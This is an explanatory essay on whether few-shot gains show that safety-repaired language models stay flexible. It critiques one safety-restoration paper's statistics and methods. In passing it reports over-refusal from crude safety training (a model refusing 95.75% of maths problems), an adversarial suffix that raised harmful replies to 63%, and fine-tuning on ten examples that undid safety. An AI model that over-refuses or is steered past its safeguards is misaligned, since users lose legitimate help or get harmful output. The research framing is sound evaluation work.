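# Few-shot generalisation as evidence of flexibility in safety-trained language models

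## Few-shot testing, safety training and the meanings of flexibility

A few-shot test measures how well a language model performs a task when its prompt contains a few worked examples. Researchers devised the test to compare general-purpose models, but some developers of safety methods now use it to check that making a model safer has not made it rigid. A safety method here is any procedure that makes a model safer or restores safety that later training weakened. The developers apply their method, test the model with and without examples in the prompt, find that the examples still raise its score, and conclude that the model has stayed adaptable.

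In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) use few-shot generalisation as evidence of flexibility in Llama-2 7B Chat, a small open chat model from Meta. The original model complied with none of the harmful requests in their test set. After they trained it further on Dolly, an ordinary dataset of 15,000 instructions and responses, it gave harmful replies to 21.4% of them, and their repair method brought the rate back to zero. They then tested the repaired model on six sets of commonsense questions, first with no examples and then with five. The examples raised accuracy on all six sets, by between 0.9 and 5.0 percentage points, and on five of them the gain was larger than under any of the four alternatives they compared. Bach and colleagues take the rise as a measure of rapid adaptation, which a safety repair ought to leave intact. Whether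 such small gains show that a model is adaptable depends on what safety training does to it and on what "adaptable" means.

### What each stage of training changes

A language model starts as a program that predicts the next piece of text. During pretraining, developers run it on an enormous body of writing and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words), about 85% of which come from a general crawl of the web.

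This stage produces a base model, which continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

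Post-training is all training after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect instructions paired with good responses and adjust the model's weights to make each response more probable after its instruction. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that the training signal comes only from the response, and that the dataset is far smaller than in pretraining, with tens or hundreds of thousands of samples and sometimes fewer. They describe a common view that the model already has most of the relevant knowledge and that fine-tuning activates it.

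Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of several answers is better, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements as a score, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same aim but trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. Lambert notes that supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce one given text, token by token, whereas preference training acts on whole responses and also reduces the probability of the kinds of response that people liked less.

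Safety training is the part of post-training meant to keep a model from producing harmful outputs or taking harmful actions. In its simplest form, developers pair harmful requests with refusals, mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, and train the model on the mixture using standard supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

### Why a safety method might cost flexibility

All of these stages make some responses more likely and others less so. For preference training with the usual restraint, a penalty for straying from the starting model, the ideal result has an exact form, which Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out:

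π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible answer, π₀ is the probability of that answer before training, π is its probability after training, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training favours answers with higher reward. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one receives 0.1 more reward than the other. With β at 10, the favoured answer has a probability of 73% after training; with β at 50, it has more than 99%. Training can therefore make the model almost certain to give an answer that only a slight majority of raters preferred.

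Often that is the intention. Nobody wants a model that gives dangerous instructions one time in ten because one rater in ten approved. But the same pressure also applies to legitimate alternatives. The formula treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model answers every prompt with the same weights, so training in one context also changes its answers in others. Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, and excluded all questions about work and family from the training data. The models moved about as strongly on work and family as on the topics they had trained on.

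Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the narrowing stage by stage in Olmo 3, an open model family released with a copy from each training stage. They drew 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks and computed how much the answers differed in meaning. The finished Instruct model kept 34% of the base model's diversity. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for a loss of 38 percentage points, DPO for 23 and the final round of reinforcement learning for 5. Some of this loss is improvement, because a model that stops making varied mistakes also becomes less diverse. When they counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a programming benchmark, compared with 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. A model that gives one answer by default may also still produce others when the prompt calls for them, and diversity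 scores don't measure whether it can.

Safety training in particular can make a model refuse harmless requests. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains harmless parts, such as "can you help me" and "create a video", and training that pairs the whole request with a refusal can teach the model to associate those parts with refusing too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, demonstrated this effect on a version of Llama 3 whose safety behaviour had been removed. They fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals, plus about 22,000 ordinary instructions to keep it helpful. The share of harmful prompts that succeeded on one test set fell from 86% to about 1%, but the share of grade-school maths problems that the model refused rose from zero to 95.75%. When they replaced the 22,000 ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests, made by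 removing the harm from the harmful ones, maths refusals fell to about 1% and the success rate of the harmful prompts rose to 8%.

This is a crude recipe, and few commercial models ever behaved so badly. Lambert recalls that some chat models in 2023 refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, but he thinks such refusals have since become less prominent. He attributes them more to choices about data and deployment than to RLHF itself. This is consistent with the difference that 248 well-chosen requests made in the work of Xue and colleagues. The risk of this loss therefore varies with the recipe, and a developer who wants to rule it out has to test for it.

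### Putting examples in the prompt

Take a housing office that wants to sort messages from tenants. A zero-shot prompt contains the instruction and no worked examples:

```
Sort the message by how soon we must act.

Message: The lift has stopped between floors.
Label:
```

A model might reasonably continue with "Urgent", "High priority" or a paragraph of advice. A three-shot prompt puts three worked examples, or demonstrations, in front of the same question:

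```
Sort the message by how soon we must act.

Message: The hall light flickers.
Label: this month

Message: Water is coming through my ceiling.
Label: today

Message: The back gate squeaks.
Label: this month

Message: The lift has stopped between floors.
Label:
```

Now "today" is a likely continuation, though only the text in front of the model has changed. In-context learning means that material in the prompt alters a model's answers while its weights stay fixed. Few-shot testing compares scores under the two sorts of prompt. The few-shot gain is few-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy on the same task.

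Few-shot testing became standard with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020). Until then, getting good results on a language task typically meant fine-tuning a model on thousands of labelled examples. A 2019 attempt to specify tasks through the prompt scored only 4% on Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100. Its accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA was 64.3% with none, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores also tended to widen as models grew, which suggested to them that larger models were better at using the prompt's contents.

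*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) leaves open, in a footnote, whether the model learns a task from scratch when it reads the examples or recognises a pattern from its training. Later usage has been looser. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, observes that practitioners often say "in-context learning" when a model appears to be picking up a new task. Base models needed demonstrations to show that they should answer a question at all, but post-training now teaches models most of this. Lambert describes how evaluation changed as a result, first to zero-shot questions and then to prompts that let the model write out its reasoning. A five-shot test of a chat model therefore applies a method from the base-model period to a system that needs the examples much less.

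Few-shot prompting is also easy to confuse with fine-tuning on a few examples, which does change the weights. Demonstrations affect the model only while they are in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning affects every later conversation. Bach and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which GPT-3.5 Turbo became consistently unsafe after fine-tuning on just ten adversarial examples. A report that a model "adapts from ten examples" could describe either procedure, and the two have very different consequences for safety.

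### Three things that people call flexibility

In the broadest sense, a flexible model adapts its behaviour to a new task, rule or user, given a little information about what they require. Researchers use the word "flexibility" for at least three abilities.

One meaning is learning a new task from examples, as when the housing office shows a model three sorted messages and expects it to sort the fourth. The examples may teach the model something new, or they may bring out something it could already do, which *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls capability elicitation. The questions that Bach and colleagues chose look closer to elicitation. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, their repaired model scored 75.4% with no examples and 79.8% with five, so it had most of the competence before it saw any examples. By contrast, the housing office drew its own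 line between "today" and "this month", so a model has to learn it from the prompt.

Another kind of flexibility is taking up a perspective that goes against the model's default. Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may suggest recipes with meat or dairy to a stranger, which does no harm as long as it switches when the user mentions being vegan. Sorensen and colleagues describe a user who wants an email in their own style and supplies some earlier emails to copy. Both groups call this ability in-context steerability. Here the demonstrations or instructions have to override a preference that training put into the model, which is harder than confirming one. Dierking and colleagues distinguish steerability from the default itself, because a model can favour one view when nobody specifies and still argue the other faithfully on request. Sorensen and colleagues tested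 elicitation and steerability side by side and found that ordinary instruction tuning mostly spared elicitation but often damaged steerability. A few-shot gain on science questions is therefore weak evidence about steerability.

People also call a system flexible when its owner can change the safety rule itself. A gaming forum may want to catch posts about cheating in the game, while a shopping site may want to catch fake reviews. Each could use a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or replies as allowed or not allowed. A traditional guard model learns from thousands of labelled examples without being given the written policy behind the labels, so developers must retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that take the policy as part of the input, so a developer can revise the rule by editing a document. OpenAI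 concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models when they reason from the policy alone. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) had earlier applied a similar idea to the assistant itself, with a written safety configuration that only authorised users may modify, and only through a review. More flexibility in this third sense is good only when the right people control it, because a model that anybody could talk into a new safety rule would not be safe.

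A model holds up under distribution shift if it behaves well when inputs or settings differ from those of training. This differs from all the other properties because the model is given no examples of the right behaviour. A model can adapt well to demonstrations and still fail on an unfamiliar kind of input, or the other way round.

The difference matters when choosing a safety method, because the customer who supplies helpful examples is seldom the person who sends the dangerous request. After Bach and colleagues applied their repair to a newer model, Llama-3.1 8B, it gave harmful replies to 3.0% of the harmful requests in their test set. When they repeated the requests with four tokens added to steer the model past its usual refusal, the rate rose to 63.0%. That was still better than the 78.4% for the model without the repair, but a buyer who had seen only the gains on commonsense questions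 would not have known how often the added tokens worked.

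## How a few-shot test of a safety method is built and scored

A few-shot test of a safety method compares at least three versions of one model: the original, a copy given further training, and a copy given the same training plus the safety method. The developers choose the tasks, examples, prompt layout and scoring rule, then test each version with and without examples in the prompt. Some of these choices can shift accuracy by five points or more, whereas the five methods that Bach and colleagues tested on Llama-2 7B Chat scored within 2.4 points of one another on average.

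### The repair and its competitors

Bach and colleagues set out to undo the damage that ordinary fine-tuning does to safety training. They fine-tuned their models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains a much smaller added set. They measured the loss on various texts before and after fine-tuning; a higher loss means the model gives a text a lower probability. Across 330 harmful instructions, the losses before and after had a correlation of 0.992 in Llama-2 7B, so the order of the texts by probability barely changed. On the Dolly instructions the correlation was only 0.056. They infer that fine-tuning pushes safety behaviour into a less influential part of the weights without erasing it. But the correlation concerns only the order of the texts, and the fine-tuned model gave harmful replies far more often than the original.

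Their repair makes harmful text less probable while holding ordinary performance nearly constant:

maximise L_harm(θ), subject to L_task(θ) ≤ L_task(θ_tuned) + ε

Here θ stands for the LoRA weights, θ_tuned for their values after fine-tuning, L_harm and L_task for the loss on harmful and ordinary text, and ε for a small allowance, which they set at 0.1. They find the direction in which to move the weights from

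Δθ = H⁻¹ ∇L_harm

The gradient ∇L_harm points in the direction that raises the loss on harmful text fastest. H measures how sharply the task loss curves upwards as the weights move in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H shortens the step in directions where ordinary performance would soon suffer and lengthens it in directions where performance would barely change. H is too large to compute in full, so Bach and colleagues approximate it from about ten pairs of weight changes and gradient changes, and they repeat the procedure three times. On Llama-2 7B, each round took about seven minutes on one graphics processor.

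Plain LoRA fine-tuning, with no protection, is the control. The other three baselines are published safety methods. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training so that later fine-tuning does less harm. Safe LoRA projects the fine-tuning update towards the direction in which safety training moved the weights. SaLoRA adds a fixed module that keeps newly learned features separate from those the original safety behaviour depends on.

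The choice of control can decide the result. In *Guardrails in Logit Space*, Bach and Tran (2026) tested a later safety method by fine-tuning with LoRA on commonsense questions and measuring plain accuracy on eight benchmarks. They varied LoRA's rank, which governs how many weights it adds. At rank 16, the untreated model averaged 66.8% and the treated one 67.8%. At rank 32, the untreated model fell to 50.8%, while the treated one scored 67.5%. The method's apparent benefit grew from 1.0 point to 16.7 because the control got worse. The treated model's stability across ranks may be a real advantage, but reporting only the rank-32 result would mislead readers about how the method performs against a well-tuned control.

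### Few-shot gain and the difference in gain

In symbols, with Z for a model's zero-shot accuracy on a benchmark and F for its few-shot accuracy, the few-shot gain is

G = F − Z

and the difference in gain between a treated model T and an untreated one U is

D = G_T − G_U = (F_T − Z_T) − (F_U − Z_U)

A positive D means that the examples helped the treated model more than they helped the comparison model. On ARC-Challenge, the harder of two sets of school science questions, the repaired model scored 49.7% with five examples, a gain of 5.0 points over its implied zero-shot score of 44.7%. Plain LoRA gained 1.8 points, so D is 3.2.

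The table compares the repaired model with SaLoRA, which has the highest five-shot average among the alternatives. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, PIQA of practical problems with two possible solutions, HellaSwag of passages to continue, and WinoGrande of sentences with a gap to fill. The zero-shot figures are the published five-shot scores minus the published gains.

| Benchmark | Repaired model, zero-shot → 5-shot | SaLoRA, zero-shot → 5-shot | Difference in gain |
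|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 44.7 → 49.7 (+5.0) | 45.9 → 48.3 (+2.4) | +2.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.4 → 79.8 (+4.4) | 76.4 → 79.4 (+3.0) | +1.4 |
| BoolQ | 79.7 → 82.2 (+2.5) | 78.8 → 82.3 (+3.5) | −1.0 |
| HellaSwag | 57.8 → 58.7 (+0.9) | 57.0 → 57.3 (+0.3) | +0.6 |
| PIQA | 76.9 → 78.2 (+1.3) | 78.2 → 78.0 (−0.2) | +1.5 |
| WinoGrande | 67.8 → 72.2 (+4.4) | 68.7 → 72.5 (+3.8) | +0.6 |

The repaired model has the largest gain of the five methods on every benchmark except BoolQ. On ARC-Easy and PIQA, however, it also has the lowest zero-shot score of the five, which makes its gain larger for any given few-shot score. On PIQA it finishes only 0.2 points ahead of the other model in the table, but its gain is 1.5 points larger because it started 1.3 points behind. Bach and colleagues interpret its PIQA gain as a sign that the repair better preserves physical commonsense, but its last-place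 zero-shot score is evidence against that.

Averaged over the six benchmarks, the repaired model scores 70.1% with five examples and SaLoRA scores 69.6%. Without examples, they score 67.1% and 67.5%. The repaired model's average gain is therefore about one point larger, but nearly half of that difference comes from its lower starting score. A method that made a model worse at answering without examples but left its five-shot score unchanged would increase the gain. Conversely, a strong model that needs no examples can do poorly on this measure, because its gain stays near zero whatever a safety method has done to it. Developers should therefore report Z and F along with the gain.

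Testing whether the repair left few-shot learning intact would mean replacing U with the original chat model, but Bach and colleagues' few-shot comparison does not include that model. A separate comparison gives its zero-shot score on ARC-Challenge, 43.3%, but there is no matching five-shot score, so its gain is unknown and could be more or less than the repaired model's 5.0 points. The separate comparison does show that ordinary ability survived. The repaired model scored within two points of the original on all four zero-shot tasks, which cover ARC-Challenge, grade-school maths, toxicity detection and truthfulness.

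### Choosing and ordering the demonstrations

Demonstrations normally come from a benchmark's training questions, so that they don't overlap with the test. A developer can pick them by hand or draw them at random. Random draws are easy to automate, but a set of five may include a badly written question, or have four answers of "A" and one of "B". *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, avoids both problems with a fixed prompt for each benchmark, containing five good examples whose correct answers are spread evenly over the labels. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes an open model family, follows the same standard.

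The order of the examples can affect the model's answers because each order is a different prompt. Five examples can be arranged in 120 ways. If the last three all had the answer "A", the prompt might bias the model towards "A" on the next question. Using the same examples in the same order for every model makes a comparison repeatable, but it doesn't show whether another set would have ranked the models differently.

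Luck in the choice of demonstrations affects F but not Z, so it directly changes the gain. If the whole benchmark uses one set of demonstrations, adding test questions doesn't average out that luck. The remedy is to run several sets in several orders and report the spread. Gu and colleagues found that scores were stable under small changes to the examples within their own guidelines, but they expected randomly drawn examples to produce larger differences. They also cite earlier work in which formatting and examples together changed accuracy on a task by as much as 80%.

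Using five demonstrations is a convention, and some tests use more. A widely used public leaderboard gave models 25 for ARC-Challenge, 10 for HellaSwag and 5 for WinoGrande. Gu and colleagues settled on five because adding more takes more computation and, according to earlier analyses, rarely changes scores much. Testing with only one number of examples doesn't show how much each example adds. In GPT-3's results on TriviaQA, the first example raised the score more than all the later ones combined. A developer who tests with one, two and five examples can see whether the first accounts for most of the gain, as it might if the model only needed to see what an answer looks like.

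Bach and colleagues do not say how they chose or ordered their five examples, or whether they repeated the test with others.

### Turning output into a score

All six of their benchmarks are multiple choice, and developers score such questions in two main ways. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the letter with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. In the completion format, the prompt contains the question alone. The developer puts each option in the answer's place in turn and computes how probable the model makes it. Long options suffer here, because every extra token multiplies in another probability below one. Many developers therefore divide the logarithm of the probability by the option's length:

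score(a) = ln P(a | q) / number of characters in a

where q is the question and a an option. Another correction compares the option's probability after the question with its probability after the bare word "Answer:".

score(a) = ln [ P(a | q) / P(a | "Answer:") ]

This keeps a phrase from scoring lower merely because it is rare. Gu and colleagues give the example of "Whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to produce than "Bathtub" regardless of the question.

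The format alone can change a score more than a safety method does. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on ARC-Challenge in the completion format and 78.6% with lettered options, both times with 25 examples. For the base version of Llama 2 7B, Gu and colleagues collected six published scores on the same benchmark and added their own. The seven scores range from 43.2% to 54.2%. The four zero-shot scores among them span 5.3 points, which is more than the repaired model's gain of 5.0 points, the largest in its row.

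A gain is therefore meaningful only if Z and F were measured with the same format and scoring rule. Bach and colleagues do not state their scoring rule, and their HellaSwag results suggest that it matters. Their five fine-tuned chat models score between 54.6% and 58.7%, while Gu and colleagues measured 78.9% for base Llama 2 7B with five examples. Chat training, the later fine-tuning and the scoring rule could each have contributed to this gap of at least 20 points. Comparisons within Bach and colleagues' table are safer, provided that all five models were tested in the same way.

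### Questions the model may have met before

Public test questions circulate on the web and end up in pretraining data, a problem called contamination. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers looked for long runs of tokens that appeared in both a test question and the training text. On HellaSwag, 848 of 10,042 questions had at least 80% of their tokens in such runs. The 7B base model answered 83.7% of these correctly, compared with 70.5% of the questions with little or no overlap. Excluding the 848 questions lowers the model's overall score by about one point, which is roughly what the repaired model gained on HellaSwag. An independent check in *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar share for HellaSwag, 8.3%.

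Meta found enough evidence of inflated scores on only two benchmarks, HellaSwag and MMLU (a broad collection of exam questions). For the next generation of models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists PIQA alongside HellaSwag as heavily affected, but those models had different training data.

Contamination tends to raise both Z and F and shrink the gain, because a model that has memorised an answer doesn't need examples to produce it. All five models come from the same pretraining run, so much of this effect should cancel in the difference in gain. Contamination is a bigger problem for the claim of rapid adaptation, since five examples can hardly teach a task the model has already seen.

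### Sampling error

Even with perfect prompts, the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge are only a sample of the similar questions that somebody could have written. The standard error (SE) is the typical distance between a measured score and the score on an unlimited supply of such questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked right or wrong, where p is the score and n the number of questions:

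SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For the repaired model on ARC-Challenge, the standard error is √(0.497 × 0.503 / 1,172), or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 46.8% to 52.6%, which includes SaLoRA's 48.3%. The next table repeats the calculation for the other benchmarks, assuming that Bach and colleagues used the full test sets, whose sizes Gu and colleagues list.

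| Benchmark | Questions | Standard error of the repaired model's 5-shot score | Its 5-shot lead over SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 1.5 | +1.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 0.8 | +0.4 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.5 | +1.4 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 1.3 | −0.3 |

Comparing two models on the same questions takes one more step. If both find the same questions hard, part of the luck in the choice of questions affects them equally and cancels. Miller writes the standard error of the difference as

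SE(A − B) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' results, question by question. On ARC-Challenge, an r of zero gives 2.1 points. An r of 0.5 gives 1.5, the same as for one model alone, which is also the rule of thumb that Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, drew from more than 100,000 pairs of models. An r of 0.9 gives 0.65. The repaired model's lead of 1.4 points amounts to about 16 questions. By Wang's rule that is less than one standard error, and ordinary luck could explain it. At 0.9 it would be just over two, enough to pass the usual test. Five models with the same parent and the same fine-tuning data may well agree that closely, but only the results for individual questions could show it.

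HellaSwag has far more questions, and the 1.4-point lead there is nearly three standard errors by the same rule, so it is probably real. But 0.8 points of that lead were already there before the models saw any examples, so it reflects how well the repaired model handles HellaSwag more than how it uses demonstrations.

The difference in gain, D, is noisier still because it combines four scores. If each gain has about the standard error of a single score, as in Wang's rule, and the two gains vary independently, the standard error of D is √2 times that of one score, or 2.1 points on ARC-Challenge. None of the six differences in gain between the repaired model and SaLoRA reaches two standard errors. Two of the differences between the repaired model and plain LoRA do. The repaired model gained 3.4 points more on ARC-Easy and 2.1 points less on BoolQ. In both cases, the model with the lower zero-shot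 score gained more.

The evidence looks stronger when the six benchmarks are taken together. On average, the repaired model's gain exceeds SaLoRA's by about 1.0 point and plain LoRA's by 1.3, with a standard error near 0.6 under the same assumptions. Only the difference from plain LoRA passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. If five methods were equally good and their gains varied by chance, independently on each benchmark, a method named in advance would have the largest gain on five or more of the six only about once in 600 trials. The choice of benchmark questions therefore probably doesn't fully account for the repaired model's larger gains, but the lower starting scores still partly explain them.

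These calculations leave out chance variation between sets of demonstrations and between training runs. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed and found significant differences more often than chance would predict on one question-answering benchmark, but less often on HellaSwag. Bach and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs for their few-shot test, which is common practice. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, observes that the field has largely treated scores as exact measurements.

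### When the prompt itself is unfamiliar

A standard few-shot prompt is a document in which questions and answers alternate. Base models are trained on many such documents. A dialogue model's most recent training was on conversations, in which a user's message is followed by the model's reply, so a block of solved exam questions may be an unusual input for it.

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, ran into this problem when they tested Sparrow, DeepMind's dialogue agent. Most of Sparrow's reinforcement learning had used one fixed opening prompt, a sample conversation that demonstrated good behaviour. They judged that a standard zero-shot or few-shot prompt would be "very out-of-distribution", or unlike anything in that training. So they put the examples after the usual opening prompt and rewrote them as conversation,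 with each question as a user's turn and each answer as Sparrow's.

In this form, Sparrow's few-shot score on MMLU's 14,041 questions did not differ significantly from the score of the same underlying model given the opening prompt but no further training. Glaese and colleagues also compared the two models subject by subject, but individual subjects had too few questions to distinguish them. If they had kept the plain layout and seen a drop, they could not have known whether training had damaged Sparrow's knowledge, its use of examples or only its handling of an unusual prompt.

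An unfamiliar layout can distort the gain from examples in either direction. It may lower the zero-shot score more, because the few-shot examples show what sort of answer is wanted, and this makes the gain look too large. It may instead lower the few-shot score more, because five solved questions in a row look less like a conversation than one question does, and this makes the gain look too small. A safety method that keeps a model closer to its original chat behaviour could then score differently from other methods for reasons unrelated to learning from examples. Testing every model in both layouts would separate the effect of layout from that of learning. Gu and colleagues developed OLMES on base models and left open how to divide a few-shot prompt into messages for a chat model. Bach and colleagues tested a chat model, but their description fits either layout.

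### What the result supports, and better controls

Bach and colleagues also tested how robust their repair is, but on other models. In the adversarial test, which used Llama-3.1 8B, the repaired model's rate of harmful replies rose from 3.0% to 63.0%. The original model's rate in that test was 47.4%, so the repair did not restore all of the lost protection. In a third test, they added random changes to the weights of Qwen 2.5 7B and scored how well the model stayed safe. The repair scored 56.1, SaLoRA 32.1 and plain LoRA 21.1. No single model went through all three tests, so the results can't show that flexibility and robustness occur together in one repaired model.

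The harmful-reply rates also have sampling errors. With 382 requests, the standard error is about 0.9 points at 3.0% and 2.5 points at 63.0%. The repaired Llama-2 model's rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8%. In the ordinary test, a classifier model labelled the replies, with human review, and this labelling adds further error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors which ignore the choice of judge model and the wording of its prompt were 53 to 70% too small in applications to safety and political ideology. A correction of that size would make the standard errors two to three times as large, which could obscure a difference of a few points between two methods but not a gap of 60 points.

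After the repair, Llama-2 7B Chat could still use five examples on familiar multiple-choice questions, and it scored about as well as the best alternative. Bach and colleagues also claim that the repair enhances the model's ability to use examples, but their figures do not establish this, because the repaired model had lower starting scores and the original model is missing from the comparison.

The easiest improvement would be to add the original model's five-shot scores. The next easiest would be to add results for individual questions, which allow a paired comparison. The developers could also repeat the test with several sets of demonstrations and several training runs, and run the adversarial and weight-change tests on the same repaired model. To support a claim that the model adapts to something new, the test needs at least one task whose rule the model can learn only from the demonstrations,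 such as the housing office's private rule for separating "today" from "this month".

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes further controls, taken from earlier work on whether faster ways of running a model reduce the quality of its output. One is a null test, which compares two samples of the same model, where no true effect exists. For a safety method, a developer could fine-tune two copies of a model without any protection and compare their gains. If the gains differed by two points, a difference of 2.6 points between methods would mean little. The earlier work also used positive controls, which have a known effect that the test should detect. For a safety method, a developer could use a deliberately damaged model to confirm that the benchmarks can detect a loss of flexibility.

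It also fixed equivalence bounds in advance, which matters most for a claim that something has survived. Failing to find a significant difference proves little, because a small test seldom detects a difference even when it exists. The developer should first decide how large a loss would be acceptable, say one point of few-shot gain, and then show that the whole confidence interval for D lies within one point of zero. With accuracy near 50% and the assumptions used above, an interval that narrow requires about 19,200 questions. The six benchmarks contain 19,965 questions in total, half of them from HellaSwag.

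## What the examples in a prompt teach a model

Even a precisely measured few-shot gain does not show that a model learned anything new from its examples. Suppose a base model reads a film review followed by the word "Sentiment:". It may be able to tell praise from complaint but still continue with "bittersweet" or a sentence about the director, which the scoring rule counts as wrong. A few examples show that the answer must be "positive" or "negative", and the score jumps. With the housing office's private rule, the model has to infer the rule itself from the examples, not just the answer format.

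Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call these two abilities task recognition and task learning. In pure task recognition, the model uses the example inputs and the range of labels, but ignores which label belongs to which input:

P(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = P(y | x, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ})

Here x is the new input, y is a possible answer, and the pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ) are the k demonstrations. The right-hand side groups the inputs and labels separately, without recording which label belongs to which input. If the equation holds, a developer could shuffle the labels among the examples without changing the model's prediction. In task learning the pairing matters, because the model learns the rule from it.

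### One task with four sets of labels

Researchers separate the two abilities by changing the labels in the prompt and leaving the inputs alone. A sentiment task with four examples might look like this:

| Review | Correct | Random | Abstract | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. | positive | negative | 1 | negative |
| Two hours I want back. | negative | negative | 0 | positive |
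| The cast is superb. | positive | positive | 1 | negative |
| The ending makes no sense. | negative | positive | 0 | positive |
| *New:* I would happily see it again. | positive | no rule to follow | 1 | negative |

With correct labels, recognition and learning both lead to "positive", so a right answer can't show which of them produced it.

Assigning random labels to the example reviews removes the rule linking reviews to labels but keeps the reviews, the two label words and the layout. A model that still labels a positive review "positive" must be relying on what it learned in training.

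Replacing the label words with abstract labels such as 1 removes their meaning, and researchers usually remove any instruction as well. Only the example pairs then show that 1 goes with praise, so the model needs task learning to succeed.

Flipping the labels in a prompt tests whether the examples can override what the model learned about the task in training. If the input is positive, a model that follows the examples answers "negative", while a model that merely recognises the task as sentiment analysis answers "positive".

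### Random and abstract labels in older models

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) found that the labels in a prompt's examples seemed to matter surprisingly little. It tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, usually with 16 examples. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by zero to five points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even when every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of its few-shot gain on the multiple-choice questions, though it did much worse in classification.

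Other parts of the prompt mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing the model what sort of text to expect and which answers were allowed.

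One of the six models, MetaICL, had received extra training in using demonstrations. Random labels lowered its performance the least, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues infer that this training encouraged it to ignore how inputs were paired with labels and use simpler features such as the format. A model can thus improve substantially with few-shot examples while making almost no use of the rule in them, and an ordinary few-shot test would not reveal this.

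Min and colleagues' multiple-choice datasets included ARC, the school science questions on which Bach and colleagues' repaired model gained most. A solved question about magnets doesn't give a model the answer to one about rainfall, but it can show what an answer looks like. Repeating Bach and colleagues' five-shot test with wrong answers in the examples would show how much of the gain depends on the examples' content.

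Pan and colleagues studied how the two abilities change with model size and the number of examples. They used 16 classification datasets and three families of base models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. For the abstract version, they used numbers as labels and drew a new assignment for every prompt, because they had found that training leads models to associate even "0" with "negative".

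Scores with random labels changed little as models grew or were given more examples. The smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples, already beat guessing by about 10 points. Scores with abstract labels started lower but rose with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary numbers as with the correct words, while the largest LLaMA model fell somewhat short. Scores with abstract labels rose less steeply on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

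So, at least in that period, small models could recognise a task from its examples, but the ability to learn a new one emerged with scale. Pan and colleagues accept that even this learning could count as an advanced form of recognition, because a model that maps 1 to praise may be linking the new label to a concept of sentiment it already had.

### Learning that stops short

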